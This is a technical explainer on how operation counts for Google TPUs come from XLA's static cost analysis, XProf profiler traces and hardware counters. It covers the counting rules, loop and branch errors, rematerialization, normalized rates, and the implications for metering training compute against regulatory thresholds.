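# How operations are counted on Google TPUs: compiler estimates, profiler traces and hardware counters

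## TPUs, their profiler and the problem of counting operations

A Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) is a chip that Google designs for machine learning, uses for its own models and rents to customers through Google Cloud. XProf, the profiler for these chips, records what a program did on the hardware over a short stretch of its run, so that an engineer can see where the time went. XProf also reports rates of arithmetic, in floating-point operations per second. Usually, only the time in these rates is measured on the chip. The number of operations comes from XLA, the compiler that translates a developer's program into TPU instructions, according to *HLO Op Stats Tool*, part of the documentation from OpenXLA, the open-source project that now hosts XProf.

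XLA cannot estimate operation counts for code it did not generate. Programmers who write their own TPU routines can therefore see 0.0 GFLOP/s (billions of operations per second) and 0.0% use of the matrix unit while that unit is busy. OpenXLA's *Custom Call Profiling* lists this among its "field gotchas". The chip has its own counters, but they record physical events such as instructions and busy cycles, and much of the detailed access to them dates from 2026. The value of a TPU figure depends on its source, and readers need to know roughly what is on the chip and how a program gets there to see why.

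### What a TPU contains

Most of the arithmetic in neural networks is matrix multiplication, and Google designed the TPU around it. Each chip has one or more TensorCores, its main compute cores. (Nvidia uses almost the same name, Tensor Core, for a much smaller unit inside its GPUs.) A TensorCore contains one or more matrix multiply units (MXUs), a vector unit and a scalar unit.

The MXU is a square grid of multiply-accumulators. Each cell multiplies two numbers, adds the product to a running sum and passes the result to the next cell. According to Google Cloud's *TPU architecture*, the chip first loads the network's parameters into the grid from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the main memory attached to the chip, and then streams the data through. The sums build up as they cross the grid, without further memory access until the multiplication is finished. The inputs are normally in bfloat16,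 a 16-bit number format, and the sums in a 32-bit one.

In versions before v6e, the MXU's grid measures 128 by 128 cells and performs 16,384 multiply-accumulates per clock cycle. In v6e and the newer TPU7x, it measures 256 by 256 and performs 65,536. Google Cloud gives a figure of "16K" per cycle for every MXU, which is correct only for the smaller grid. Using that figure to convert busy cycles into operations on v6e or TPU7x would give a quarter of the correct number.

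The other units do arithmetic too. The vector unit handles general computation such as activation functions and softmax (the step that turns a list of scores into probabilities), while the scalar unit handles control flow and memory addresses. Some chips also have SparseCores, separate processors for the large lookup tables in recommendation models. The v6e has two per chip, and the v5p and TPU7x have four. Counting only the operations on one chip's MXU would capture most of the arithmetic a language model does on that chip but miss whatever ran on the other units. A large job runs on a slice, a group of chips joined by fast links, so the job's total is the sum over all of them.

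The newest TPU generation on sale is the seventh, Ironwood. According to Google Cloud's *Cloud TPU release notes*, its first product, TPU7x, entered preview on November 24, 2025 and became generally available on March 31, 2026. Google has also announced four eighth-generation systems. It introduced TPU 8t and TPU 8i in April 2026, and *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026) added the other two on November 9. In mid-November, Google Cloud's product page, *Tensor Processing Units*, still listed all four as "coming soon". As of early December, Google Cloud's *AI Hypercomputer release notes* listed no eighth-generation release.

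### How a program reaches the chip

A developer writes a model in a framework such as JAX, PyTorch or TensorFlow. According to OpenXLA's *Trace Viewer Tool*, XLA turns each framework operation into one or more XLA operations and compiles those for the TPU. XLA works on a graph called HLO. Each node is an operation of a known type, such as matrix multiplication, and carries the shapes and number formats of its inputs. The graph at first resembles what the developer wrote, but XLA then optimizes it, for instance by fusing neighbouring operations into one, and the result can look quite different.

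From there the compiler descends to machine instructions. It packs them into LLO bundles, which Google's *Advanced TPU optimization with XProf* (2026) defines as the specific instructions that go to the TPU's functional units in every clock cycle. One bundle can thus give work to several units at once. (The abbreviations are less settled than they look. OpenXLA expands HLO both as "High Level Operations" and as "High Level Optimizer", and LLO is "Low-Level Operations" for Google but "Low-Level Optimizer" for OpenXLA.)

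This translation from HLO graph to bundles accounts for much of the difficulty of counting operations. In the HLO graph, a matrix multiplication still has its dimensions, which determine the number of operations, so the compiler can calculate a static FLOP count before the program runs. In the stream of bundles, the multiplication has become a long series of small instructions, none of which carries the original dimensions. A counter at that level can register that a matrix instruction was issued, but converting this into a number of operations requires knowing the size of the grid, the number format and how much of the grid held useful data.

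XProf connects the two levels. According to the slides for a conference talk, Google Cloud's *XProf* (2026), the tool maps program counters, which mark the instruction the chip has reached, back to XLA operations. This links a measured span of time to a named operation in the graph, so the compiler's count for that operation can be divided by the measured time to give a rate.

### Operations, rates and the rule for matrix multiplication

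A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition, multiplication or comparable step on numbers in floating-point format. FLOPs are a count of these operations, and FLOP/s is a rate, the count divided by the seconds taken. Google and OpenXLA use "FLOPS" for either, and sometimes write "GFLOPS/s", which repeats "per second". The distinction matters in practice because a fast chip has a high rate even if it has run for only a minute, while a training run's total grows for weeks.

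For matrix multiplication there is a simple rule. Take a matrix A with m rows and k columns, and a matrix B with k rows and n columns. Their product C has m rows and n columns, so it has mn entries. To get one entry, the hardware goes along a row of A and down a column of B, multiplies the k pairs of numbers it meets and adds up the products. That takes k multiplications. It also takes k additions, if the running sum starts from zero and every product joins it, which is how a multiply-accumulator works. Each entry therefore costs 2k operations, and the whole product costs

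mn × 2k = 2mkn.

Adding up k numbers takes only k − 1 additions, so the exact total is 2mkn − mn. The difference is trivial at the sizes that matter. When m, k and n are all 4,096, the rule gives about 137 billion FLOPs, and the exact count is 17 million lower, or roughly 0.01%.

The operation count in this example does not depend on the chip. An MXU with 256 by 256 cells, fully loaded throughout, would need 1,048,576 cycles for the same 137 billion operations, and the older grid with 128 by 128 cells would need four times as many. The count would also be the same if half the numbers in A were zeros, since the formula contains only the dimensions. No comparable rule exists for a function like the exponential, because a chip can compute it in several ways with different numbers of steps, so a compiler needs a convention to count it.

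### From an internal tool to XProf

Google opened its TPUs to cloud customers as a beta in February 2018. Google's *cloud-tpu-profiler 2.4.0* is the last version of an early TPU profiling package. Its description is "Tools for capture TPU profile", and its tags include TensorFlow.

Google's engineers used an internal profiler called XProf, and the company released a fork of it (a separate public copy) as the "TensorFlow profiler". Users reached it through TensorBoard, a viewer for machine-learning logs, by installing the package tensorboard_plugin_profile. The internal tool then became much more capable than the public one. In a September 2025 post, *Supercharge ML performance on xPUs with the new XProf profiler*, Anantharaman describes how Google merged the internal functions into the public tool, moved the code to OpenXLA and renamed the result XProf. Google's teams and its customers now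 use the same profiler.

The profiler's old names are still in use, which can confuse anyone reading older instructions. Google released *tensorboard-plugin-profile 2.22.3* (2026) on May 14, 2026, and OpenXLA's current package is titled *XProf (+ Tensorboard Profiler Plugin)*. TensorBoard itself is now optional. OpenXLA's *XProf* describes it as a container for the tools, which behave identically without it.

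In 2026 the tool also got its first full academic description, at MLSys, a conference on systems for machine learning. *XProf* (Hundt, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a profiler that can monitor thousands of chips while slowing the workload by less than 1%. The slides from the talk on May 21 put the overhead on TPUs at under 0.3%. According to the same slides, XProf collects compiler metadata, hardware traces, performance counters and markers that developers place in their own code. The rates that most users look at still depend on the compiler, however. In *Unlocking TPU performance* (2026), a post from June, Google says that traditional profiling "relies heavily on compile-time static cost models" and that such models cannot capture stalled instructions, memory congestion or scheduling conflicts. The post introduced a set of tools for looking inside hand-written routines. LLO bundle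 data had become visible to outside developers only that March.

### What a meter would have to record

These tools are for engineers who want their programs to run faster. They know what they ran, they have no reason to mislead themselves, and a wrong figure wastes an afternoon. A meter, meaning a record of computing that someone other than the user is meant to rely on, has to meet a higher standard. The main reason to want one is that some laws and policy proposals attach duties to an AI model once its training has used a set total of operations, as the European Union's AI Act of 2024 does at 10^25. A large cluster can reach that total quickly. Google Cloud advertises 42.5 exaFLOP/s for a full Ironwood pod of 9,216 chips, and at that peak, which real training runs stay well below, the pod would pass 10^25 operations in about 65 hours. An outsider also can't assume that Google is always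 able to monitor TPU use, because customers have recently begun to install TPUs in their own data centers. Vahdat puts the number of TPU customers at nearly 100, including frontier AI labs.

XProf does not normally produce such a total. Google Cloud's *Profile your model on Cloud TPU VMs* advises capturing a few training steps or one block of code. To estimate the total for a whole run, someone has to multiply the count per step by the number of steps and assume that the rest of the run resembled the sample.

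The easiest quantity to total is chip time, the number of chips at work multiplied by how long they ran, because it requires no knowledge of the program. Multiplying chip time by the peak rate gives an upper limit on the number of operations. This limit is often well above the actual count, because chip time includes time spent waiting for data. The limit also depends on the number format. On v6e, the peak rate for 8-bit integers is twice that for bfloat16, so the limit for the same chip time is twice as high.

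Operations required are those in the model's mathematics, chiefly 2mkn summed over all its matrix multiplications. Anyone can calculate this total from a description of the model and the training run, without access to the chips, but the result is reliable only if the description is accurate.

Operations executed are those the hardware carried out, and they can exceed the number the model required. The most common cause is probably rematerialization, in which the program discards intermediate results to save memory and recomputes them later. The chip then does the computation twice, although the model requires it only once. Another cause is matrices that do not fill the grid. Suppose a program multiplies two matrices of 100 by 100 on an MXU with 128 by 128 cells, and the compiler fills the empty places with zeros. The multiplication requires 2 million operations. If the 100 rows of data enter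 one per cycle, the grid performs 100 × 128 × 128 multiply-accumulates, or about 3.3 million operations, and more than a third of them involve only padding. The chip time is 100 cycles plus the short delay while the grid fills and empties. If the chip then waits 900 cycles for its next data, the chip time grows roughly tenfold, but neither operation count changes. Whether multiplications by padding should count as executed is a matter of definition, and a law that refers only to "operations" leaves it open.

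XLA's static count doesn't exactly fit any of these. XProf labels recomputed operations but gives them the compiler's count like any others, so the total can exceed what the model requires. The count is still calculated from the program, so it would be the same even if the chip had done something else.

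## How the XLA compiler counts operations without running the program

XLA's static FLOP count comes from a part of the compiler called HloCostAnalysis. According to OpenXLA's *HLO Passes*, it computes the FLOP count and memory usage for all operations in a program. The compiler does most of its work on the HLO graph through several hundred passes, which rewrite the graph to make the program faster or smaller. HloCostAnalysis doesn't change the graph. It can run before or after these passes, and the two results often differ.

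The analysis goes through the graph one operation at a time. For each operation, it calls a function written for that type, which calculates a cost from the shapes of the inputs and the output. It then adds up the costs. *Cost Models in XLA GPU*, by thomasjoerg, describes this process for XLA's GPU version. The cost functions are specific to the hardware platform, and the GPU version has a specialized class for them, GpuHloCostAnalysis.

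### A rule for each type of operation

The shared rules are in XLA's public source code, in a file named hlo_cost_analysis.cc. As of 2025, the main ones were these:

| Operation | What the analysis counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication (m × k by k × n) | 2mkn FLOPs | All dimensions 1,024: 2.15 billion |
| Convolution | 2 FLOPs per multiply-add, leaving out positions where the filter lies over padding | 3 × 3 filter on a padded 32 × 32 image, one channel: 17,672 |
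| Element-wise operation (addition, multiplication, maximum) | 1 FLOP per output element | Adding two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices: 1,048,576 |
| Reduction (sum, maximum) | The cost of combining two values, times input elements minus output elements | Summing each row of such a matrix: 1,047,552 |
| Transcendental function (exponential, logarithm, tanh) | 1 per element, in a separate total | Exponential of such a matrix: 0 FLOPs, 1,048,576 transcendentals |

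OpenXLA can change these rules in any release. Google distributes the TPU part of the compiler as a binary library, libtpu, so outsiders can read the shared rules but not any that Google has added for TPUs.

XLA's rule for convolutions leaves out multiply-adds that touch the zeros padding the edges of an image. For example, a 3 × 3 filter that slides over a 32 × 32 image and produces an output of the same size extends past the image at the borders, where the program supplies zeros. Counting nine multiply-adds for each of the 1,024 output pixels would give 18,432 FLOPs, and XLA's count is about 4% lower. XLA cannot make this correction when a programmer pads a batch of short texts to a common length, because the graph contains only shapes, which do not distinguish padding from other data.

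XLA counts transcendental functions separately from FLOPs. To compute softmax over a row of n scores, the program finds the maximum (n − 1 operations), subtracts it from every score (n), takes the exponentials (n), adds them up (n − 1) and divides each by the sum (n). XLA counts this as 4n − 2 FLOPs and n transcendentals. *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026), a machine-learning paper with its own operation counter, uses 5 FLOPs per element for softmax, which is about what XLA's rules would give if each exponential counted as one FLOP.

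The choice makes little difference for language models. In an attention layer whose heads have 128 dimensions, calculating each score takes 256 FLOPs, and using it to weight the values takes another 256. Softmax adds four or five operations per score, or about 1%.

The factor of two in the matrix rule matters much more. OpenXLA's *LHS Cost Model*, which describes a scheduler inside XLA, uses the same factor and extends the formula to 2 × b × m × n × k for a batch of b matrix multiplications. But AIcrowd's *flop counting model*, the documentation for the flopscope counter, counts a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, since the hardware can execute both in one instruction. Flopscope would report 1.07 billion for the matrix example in the table. Both numbers are correct under their own conventions, so readers can't interpret a total without knowing its convention.

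XLA's FLOP estimate can also include integer operations. An example in JAX's *Ahead-of-time lowering and compilation* compiles the function 2x + y, where x and y are 32-bit integers. The compiler estimates 2.0 FLOPs, one for the multiplication and one for the addition, although the program performs no floating-point operations. A strictly floating-point total requires checking the number formats in the graph and excluding the integer operations.

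### Loops and branches

Loops are likely to cause the largest errors in a static total. Suppose a program multiplies a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix ten times in succession by another matrix of the same size. One multiplication takes 2 × 1,024³ FLOPs, or 2.15 billion, so all ten take 21.5 billion.

A JAX programmer can write the ten multiplications as an ordinary Python loop or with `jax.lax.scan`. JAX unrolls a Python loop inside a function compiled with `jit`, so the graph contains ten separate multiplications and the analysis counts 21.5 billion operations in total. JAX translates `jax.lax.scan` into a single While operation, which has a body, here containing one multiplication, and a condition that determines whether to run the body again.

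As of 2025, the public code counted the body of a While operation once. According to a comment in the code, this is because the compiler cannot always determine the number of iterations in advance. The total for the `scan` version is therefore about 2.15 billion FLOPs, a tenth of the correct count. `scan` also has a setting that puts several iterations into each pass of the loop. With five per pass, the body contains five multiplications and the loop runs twice, so the count rises to 10.7 billion, even though all three versions do the same arithmetic.

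A solver that repeats a step until the error is small enough may need 8 iterations on one input and 300 on another, so its operation count can't be determined from the program alone. The length of a `scan`, however, is fixed when JAX traces the function. Another part of XLA can often recover this length from the While operation and attach it to the graph as a known trip count, but the shared cost analysis did not multiply by it. The relevant part of the TPU compiler is closed source, so the safest check is to compile both versions of a small loop and compare the reported totals.

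Researchers who use these counts multiply by the number of iterations themselves. *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* counts operations in JAX's own representation of the program, one level above HLO, and multiplies the count for the body of a `scan` by the number of iterations. *Reasoning with Neural Cellular Automata* (2026), a paper about models that apply the same small network repeatedly, takes the operation count for one step from XLA's analysis and multiplies it by the number of steps.

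Large language models consist of many layers with identical shapes, and programmers often write them as a `scan` over the layers to shorten compilation. If a model has 60 such layers and they account for nearly all the work, counting the loop body only once gives a total about 60 times too low. A training run of 2 × 10^25 FLOPs would appear to have used about 3 × 10^23. Many programs also accumulate gradients over several small batches in an outer loop, which multiplies the error further.

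Branches cause XLA's analysis to overcount. When a program can take one of several paths, the analysis counts the operations in each and keeps the highest count, as does the counter in *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data*. This gives an upper limit for a single execution. If a step normally requires 1 billion FLOPs but every hundredth step takes a path that requires 50 billion, the static count is 50 billion per step, while the true average is 1.49 billion. If the branch is inside a loop that the analysis counts once, the two errors partly offset each other, which can't be detected from the total alone.

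### Fusions, changing shapes and outside code

When XLA has fused several operations into one routine, the analysis applies the ordinary rules to each one, so fusion normally does not change the FLOP count. It lowers the memory traffic figure, because intermediate results do not have to be written to main memory and read back. For example, computing a × b + c on arrays of 1,048,576 four-byte numbers counts as 2.1 million FLOPs with or without fusion. Without fusion, the multiplication and the addition each read two arrays and write one, for a total of about 25 MB. The fused routine reads three arrays and writes one, for a total of about 17 MB.

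An exception arises when the routine needs the same intermediate value more than once. As thomasjoerg explains, a GPU matrix multiplication reads its inputs repeatedly, so an operation fused into its input side may have to run again each time. The number of repeats depends on the size of the tiles the compiler cuts the matrices into. Counting each operation in the group once would miss this extra work unless a special rule adds it.

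JAX normally compiles a program for fixed shapes, which limits the problem of shapes that change during a run. A value that `scan` carries from one iteration to the next, for example, must keep the same shape. Programmers therefore tend to pad data of varying size. If a program pads a 700-token text to 1,024 tokens, the count for the ordinary layers is 46% higher than the text requires, and the count for comparing every token with every other is 114% higher. The chip does perform these extra operations, so the static count is correct for the execution but overstates the useful work. XLA can also represent a dimension that varies up to a stated limit, in which case a static calculation can use only the limit.

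*Reasoning with Neural Cellular Automata* contains a similar case. Its models consist of many cells, each with a 0.8 probability of updating at a given step. The program computes the update for every cell anyway, then discards about a fifth of the results. The paper estimates that this takes 1.25 times the arithmetic of a program that skips the dormant cells.

The public analysis records the FLOP count of custom calls, which run code that XLA did not generate, as −1, meaning "unknown". Doing this instead of stopping with an error lets it still report figures for the rest of the program. A total that treats the −1 as zero, or as an ordinary number, omits the custom code's operations, which can be much of the work when the program uses hand-written TPU kernels.

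### Before and after compilation

JAX users can request the count after JAX has translated a function into a graph (which it calls lowering) or after XLA has compiled that graph. The object produced at each stage has a `cost_analysis` method. On the lowered program, this method estimates the cost without compiler optimizations, which "may drastically affect the cost", according to a comment in JAX's source code. Only the compiled program gives an estimate that accounts for those optimizations.

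Several passes lower the count. Dead-code elimination removes operations whose results the program never uses, and constant folding replaces calculations on fixed values with their results. If a benchmark performs the ten multiplications from the earlier example in an unrolled loop but never returns the final matrix, the count is 21.5 billion before compilation and zero afterwards. Zero is correct, since the chip would do nothing. Other passes make the program faster without changing the count. For example, the algebraic simplifier turns division by a constant into multiplication by its inverse, and both count as one operation per element.

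XLA can recompute intermediate results instead of storing them, which is called rematerialization and raises the operation count. Training a neural network consists of a forward pass, which calculates the model's output, and a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the parameters. The backward pass needs many intermediate results from the forward pass, and these take up memory if they are stored. OpenXLA says that rematerialization can reduce memory usage by tens of percent and that many large models can't run without it.

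Recomputing the entire forward pass adds about a third to the arithmetic in a training step. For every matrix multiplication in the forward pass, the backward pass normally has two with the same number of operations, one for the gradient of the inputs and one for the gradient of the parameters. If the forward pass takes F operations, a training step takes about 3F, and recomputation raises this to about 4F. Programs usually recompute only part of the forward pass, so the increase is smaller.

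Programmers can mark parts of a model for recomputation with the JAX function `jax.checkpoint`, and the repeated operations are then already in the graph before compilation. Recomputation that XLA adds on its own appears only after compilation. A count from the lowered program can therefore include some recomputed operations and miss the rest.

Splitting a program over several chips changes the count by a much larger factor. The graph before compilation usually describes the whole calculation. XLA then partitions it, so the compiled program covers only one chip's share. When eight chips equally share a multiplication of 2.15 billion FLOPs, the count after compilation is 268 million. Someone unaware of the partitioning might conclude that optimization removed seven eighths of the work.

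Multiplying the count for one chip by the number of chips gives the total. Sometimes all eight chips carry out the same small calculation in full because repeating it is quicker than sending its result to the other chips. The total then counts each repeated operation eight times, although it appears only once in the original graph. This makes the total a better record of what the hardware did.

The count before compilation is closer to the operations a model requires, and the count after compilation is closer to those the chips execute. Neither matches exactly, because the earlier count can include dead code and recomputation that the programmer requested, and the later one still has the problems with loops and custom calls. A rule requiring developers to report "the compiler's FLOP count" would have to specify whether the count is taken before or after compilation and, if after, the number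 of chips.

It would also need to fix the software version. JAX's developers intend `cost_analysis` for visualization and debugging, and they warn that the structure of its output may be inconsistent across versions or "even across invocations". The method returns nothing if the backend or compiler doesn't provide the data. It used to return a list containing a single dictionary, a leftover from a plan to support several HLO modules in one program. *Compute cost-analysis on only one HLO module*, a change to JAX's code, dropped that plan and prepared the switch to a plain dictionary. A script that took the first item of the list would have failed after the switch. That is a small nuisance in debugging, but an automated record would have a gap until someone noticed.

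### What the compiler needs the counts for

These weaknesses are easier to understand given what the analysis is for. A compiler has to choose between many ways of running the same program, and it needs a rough idea of what each would cost. In the GPU version, the main use is deciding which operations to fuse. The compiler first scales the number of operations by the clock cycles each type takes, and divides the result by the number of threads that can work in parallel. This gives a compute time. Separately, it estimates the time for reading and writing memory. The predicted time for a routine is then

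max(compute time, memory time) + launch overhead.

The compiler makes the fusions with the largest predicted savings first.

A model of this kind can be quite inaccurate and still useful. According to thomasjoerg, a plot of predicted against measured times for a range of models showed a mostly linear relationship, with outliers mostly within one order of magnitude and the least accurate predictions for very cheap routines. The team found this good enough, because the compiler only has to know whether the fused version is cheaper than the unfused one. (The comparison concerned running times on GPUs, so it gives no error rate for FLOP counts on TPUs.)

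When the compiler compares two ways to run the body of a loop, it can ignore the number of iterations, because both versions would run equally often. Ignoring the iterations does make a total operation count wrong, because the operations in the loop body have to be multiplied by the number of times it runs.

XLA's latency-hiding scheduler orders operations so that the program finishes as early as possible, relying partly on measured times. For matrix multiplications, it uses tables that developers build by timing many sizes on real hardware. The scheduler divides the operation count, 2 × b × m × n × k, by the measured time to get a rate, and uses these rates to estimate times for sizes that are not in the table. OpenXLA describes these tables mainly for GPUs, but the method is similar to XProf's on TPUs, which also combines a count from a formula with a time measured on the chip.

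### Counting without a chip

Unlike a measurement, a static count is available before anyone has used a chip. In March 2025, *Trainer* (ds-hwang, 2025) proposed adding such an analysis to AXLearn, Apple's library for training models. The analysis would compile a program and estimate its memory use and amount of computation before researchers launch the job, so they could see whether arithmetic or memory would limit its speed.

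The analysis doesn't need the model's parameters or the training data either. JAX can lower and compile a program from placeholders that have only a shape and a number format. A developer could therefore keep the trained model and the data private and give an outside auditor the program and the shapes of its inputs, and the auditor could repeat the count independently.

AIcrowd prefers operation counts to running times because the same code always gives the same count, on a laptop or a server, and cache effects and overheated processors don't affect it. This is fully true of a counter like flopscope, which applies fixed formulas to the operations that the programmer calls. It is also true of XLA's count before compilation, given the same version of the software. After compilation, the count also depends on the hardware that the program is compiled for. On GPUs, for instance, XLA replaces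 some convolutions and normalizations with calls to Nvidia's cuDNN library, and the analysis can count the operations in those calls only if it has a rule for them.

Independent counters can agree closely under favourable conditions. *Reasoning with Neural Cellular Automata* rebuilt an existing model in JAX and compared several ways of counting the operations in a single step. XLA's count for the program compiled on a CPU was slightly higher than the count from PyTorch's own FLOP counter, by less than 3%. This is good evidence that the rules for ordinary operations work as intended, but the comparison covers only one model and one step, and did not use a TPU. It also leaves out the outer loop, which the paper multiplied in by hand.

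An auditor who has a correct count for one step still doesn't know how many steps were run. Suppose the compiled program performs 4 × 10^15 FLOPs per chip in each step, and the developer reports 500,000 steps on 1,024 chips. The total is about 2 × 10^24 FLOPs. Five times as many steps would bring it above 10^25, but the program, the graph and the static count would be the same, as they would if the developer had compiled the program and never run it. The number of executions has to come from a record of the run. XProf has one for the period it profiles. Its table of operations has an "Occurrences" column, which OpenXLA defines as the number of times a specific HLO operation was executed during that period.

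## How XProf combines compiler counts with measured time

A profile starts with a capture, a recording of what the program does over a short period. In JAX, the developer calls `start_trace` before the code of interest and `stop_trace` after it. The program must wait for its results before calling `stop_trace`, as OpenXLA's *Profiling JAX computations with XProf* points out. JAX sends work to the chip without waiting for it to finish, so the recording could otherwise end while the chip is still calculating.

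The developer can also start a profiling server inside the program and trigger a capture later, specifying the capture's length in milliseconds. According to OpenXLA's *Capturing profiles*, people typically do this when they notice a problem during a run.

Captures are usually short, and most users record only a few training steps. An example for TPUs in *Profiling TPU*, from the documentation for the language-model server vLLM, sets the length to 3,000 milliseconds, about a millionth of a 30-day training run. A run can have several captures, such as one of steps 1 to 3 and another of steps 8 to 10, and XProf stores each as a separate session.

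In March 2026, Google added a continuous mode that keeps roughly the last 90 seconds of data in a 2 GB buffer on the host, the computer the TPUs are attached to. When something goes wrong, the developer can save the buffer and see what led up to it. New data overwrite the old, so covering a 30-day run without gaps would take 28,800 snapshots per host. If each were about the size of the buffer, they would fill 58 TB.

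Recording adds less than 1% overhead on TPUs and, according to OpenXLA, less than 5% on GPUs. A conference poster from OpenXLA gives a lower TPU figure of under 0.3%, but that is the load on the host's processor, so it doesn't directly show how much a training step slows down. Captures are probably kept short because of the volume of data rather than the slowdown, since even a 1% slowdown would be acceptable for many purposes.

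### From program counters to named operations

A capture combines events from the host and the chip. On the host, XProf by default records markers that developers put in their code and resource-intensive steps in running the program. On the chip, it records XLA operations by default, and users can add finer compute events and synchronization events or limit how many chips it records. *How to Profile TPU Programs*, a chapter of Austin and colleagues' online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, written at Google DeepMind, looks at only one TPU because all of them typically execute the same instructions. Multiplying one chip's operation count by the number of chips relies on the same assumption.

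TPUs have a Global Timestamp Counter for timing chip events. A leader node synchronizes the counters of different machines by exchanging timestamps with them. This lets engineers compare chips, for instance to find the one that all the others were waiting for. Measuring the duration of an operation on one chip would not require synchronization, because the start and end times could come from the same clock.

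XProf translates program counters back into HLO operations, a process called symbolization. Debuggers do much the same when they turn a memory address into a function name.

The compiler supplies the information for this translation. docs.rs' *OpMetadata*, which documents one of XLA's data structures, lists what the compiler can attach to an HLO instruction, including the name of the framework operation it came from and the source file and line. So if the trace shows that the chip spent 2 milliseconds on a sequence of instructions, XProf can assign that time to a matrix multiplication and identify the line of Python it came from.

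OpenXLA's Trace Viewer displays the result as rows on a timeline. For TPUs, only the "XLA Ops" row is based directly on the recording. XProf derives the other rows, including the one for training steps, from compiler information, the developer's annotations or its own heuristics. A per-step figure therefore depends on where the program or framework marks the beginning and end of a step.

Recordings can also have gaps. XProf marks dropped trace entries in the timeline, and the continuous mode reads counters on the chip that track these losses. If entries for an operation are missing, its number of executions and total time are too low. Its average rate may still be about right, but the total number of operations will be too low.

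### One count for every execution

Clicking on an operation in Trace Viewer may show a FLOP count, which OpenXLA describes as the number of operations "executed by the op" before explaining that XLA provided it during compilation. The rate for an operation is

rate = (F × n) / T,

where F is the static FLOP count for one execution, n is the number of executions in the recording and T is the total time they took. Only n and T come from the trace.

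TensorFlow, where the profiler's public version began, defines a file format with an entry for each event and a shared entry for each type of event. The recording stores a separate duration for each execution of an operation but stores the operation's FLOP count only once, in the shared entry. As of 2025, XProf's public code read that count and multiplied it by the number of executions. It did this for two fields, `flops` and `model_flops`, and used `flops` for both if `model_flops` was empty.

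This method largely solves the problem with loops. For the `scan` with ten matrix multiplications, the static analysis may give only 2.15 billion FLOPs. The trace shows that the multiplication inside the loop ran ten times, so F × n gives the correct total of 21.5 billion. If the ten executions took 0.2 milliseconds in total, the rate was 107 TFLOP/s (trillions of operations per second), compared with 10.7 using the static count alone. The method also works for a solver whose number of iterations depends on its input, because the trace records each iteration that ran.

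Adding up operations this way can count the same work twice. XProf's tables can have a row for a loop and separate rows for the operations inside it, so a sum over all rows could include both.

The trace also records which branch a program took, but a short capture can give the wrong average for the whole run even if every recorded operation has the right count. If every hundredth step requires 50 billion FLOPs and the others 1 billion, as in the earlier example, the true average is 1.49 billion per step. A capture of three consecutive steps has a 97% chance of missing the expensive step and giving an average of 1 billion. If it includes the expensive step, the average is 17.3 billion.

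The amount of work in each execution is still an assumption. It is a very safe one for an ordinary matrix multiplication, because the compiler generated the machine code for exactly the dimensions it used in the count. It is less safe when the work depends on the data. *JAXBench* (2026), a benchmark for automatically optimized TPU routines, includes a form of attention that processes texts of different lengths together. The benchmark's formula for matrix unit use in this routine includes the length of every text in the batch, so a fixed count per execution could be right for one batch and far too high for the next.

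Outside researchers also combine compiler counts with measured times. *JAXBench* takes the FLOPs from XLA's analysis of the compiled program and the time from a trace on the chip. It runs each program 5 times to warm up and 50 times under the profiler, then reports the median time. A host clock would include the time that Python and JAX need to start the work, which can be 10–20% of the measured time for routines shorter than a millisecond. *JAXBench* uses one FLOP count for the whole program rather than a count for each operation in the trace, so a loop whose body XLA counts only once would still make the result too low.

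AMD's *Model op performance without a trace* (2026) describes a tool for AMD's chips that likewise divides FLOPs calculated from shapes by the time in a trace.

### The columns of HLO Op Stats

HLO Op Stats is XProf's most detailed table of operations. It has a row for each distinct HLO operation in the capture and sorts them by the time they took. Compiled and measured values appear side by side:

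| Column | From the compiler | From the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Program ID, operation name, shapes, framework name | Everything | – |
| Category | Most categories; XProf identifies some itself | – |
| Occurrences | – | Number of executions |
| Total time, average time, self time and their percentages | – | Durations |
| DMA stall | – | Share of time spent waiting for data transfers |
| Model GFLOPS/s | FLOPs | Time |
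| Normalized GFLOPS/s | FLOPs, adjusted for the number format | Time |
| Memory BW, HBM BW | Bytes | Time |
| Operational intensity | FLOPs and bytes | – |
| Compute/memory bound | FLOPs and bytes, compared with the chip's specifications | – |
| Rematerialization, outside compilation, autotuned | Labels | – |

An operation's total time includes any operations nested within it, while its self time excludes them. XProf ranks operations by self time so that a loop does not appear at the top merely because it contains most of the program.

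The name "Model GFLOPS/s" is easy to misread because machine-learning researchers normally use "model FLOPs" for the operations that a neural network requires in principle, without recomputation. XProf's column uses the compiler's count for each operation that ran, including recomputed ones. Anyone who wants the count without recomputation has to subtract the operations marked in the rematerialization column.

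The bandwidth columns have the same weakness as the FLOP rates. For a value of 800 GB/s in "HBM BW", the number of bytes comes from the compiler's cost analysis, not from a reading of the memory system. If the routine moves some data more often than the analysis assumes, the real traffic is higher than the table indicates.

Operational intensity is the number of FLOPs per byte of memory traffic, and both counts come from the compiler. Even if XProf calculated it by dividing FLOPs per second by bytes per second, the measured time would cancel out. The label "compute bound" or "memory bound" depends only on this ratio and the chip's specifications, not on how long the operation took. It describes what should limit the operation, but a delay may have another cause.

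"Outside compilation" marks the operations in a TensorFlow program that run on the host's processor, such as printing a value. A count of the TPU's work should exclude them.

### Normalized rates

XProf also gives rates adjusted for the number format, because chips such as the v6e are faster at lower precision. By default, it converts the compiler's count for each operation to its bfloat16 equivalent.

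An 8-bit multiplication at full speed on a v6e performs 1,836 trillion operations per second. Its utilization would be 200% if that rate were divided by the bfloat16 peak of 918 TFLOP/s. XProf halves the 8-bit operation count, so the normalized rate is 918 TFLOP/s and utilization is 100%, the same as for a bfloat16 operation at full speed.

Normalizing the rate makes sense for measuring how well a program uses the chip, but not for calculating total operations. If the 8-bit multiplication requires 17.6 trillion operations, multiplying the normalized rate by the time gives only 8.8 trillion. A rule based on the number of operations would need the unadjusted figure and a decision on whether integer operations count. The normalized figure might suit a rule based on the capacity used.

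### HLO Op Profile and wasted time

OpenXLA's *HLO Op Profile Tool* describes a second table that arranges the same information as a tree. Users begin with a program, open a category such as convolutions, and select an individual operation. At each level, XProf shows how much of the chip's peak arithmetic rate and memory bandwidth the program used. A card beside the table shows the absolute rates in TFLOP/s and GB/s, the average and total time, the number of occurrences and the shapes.

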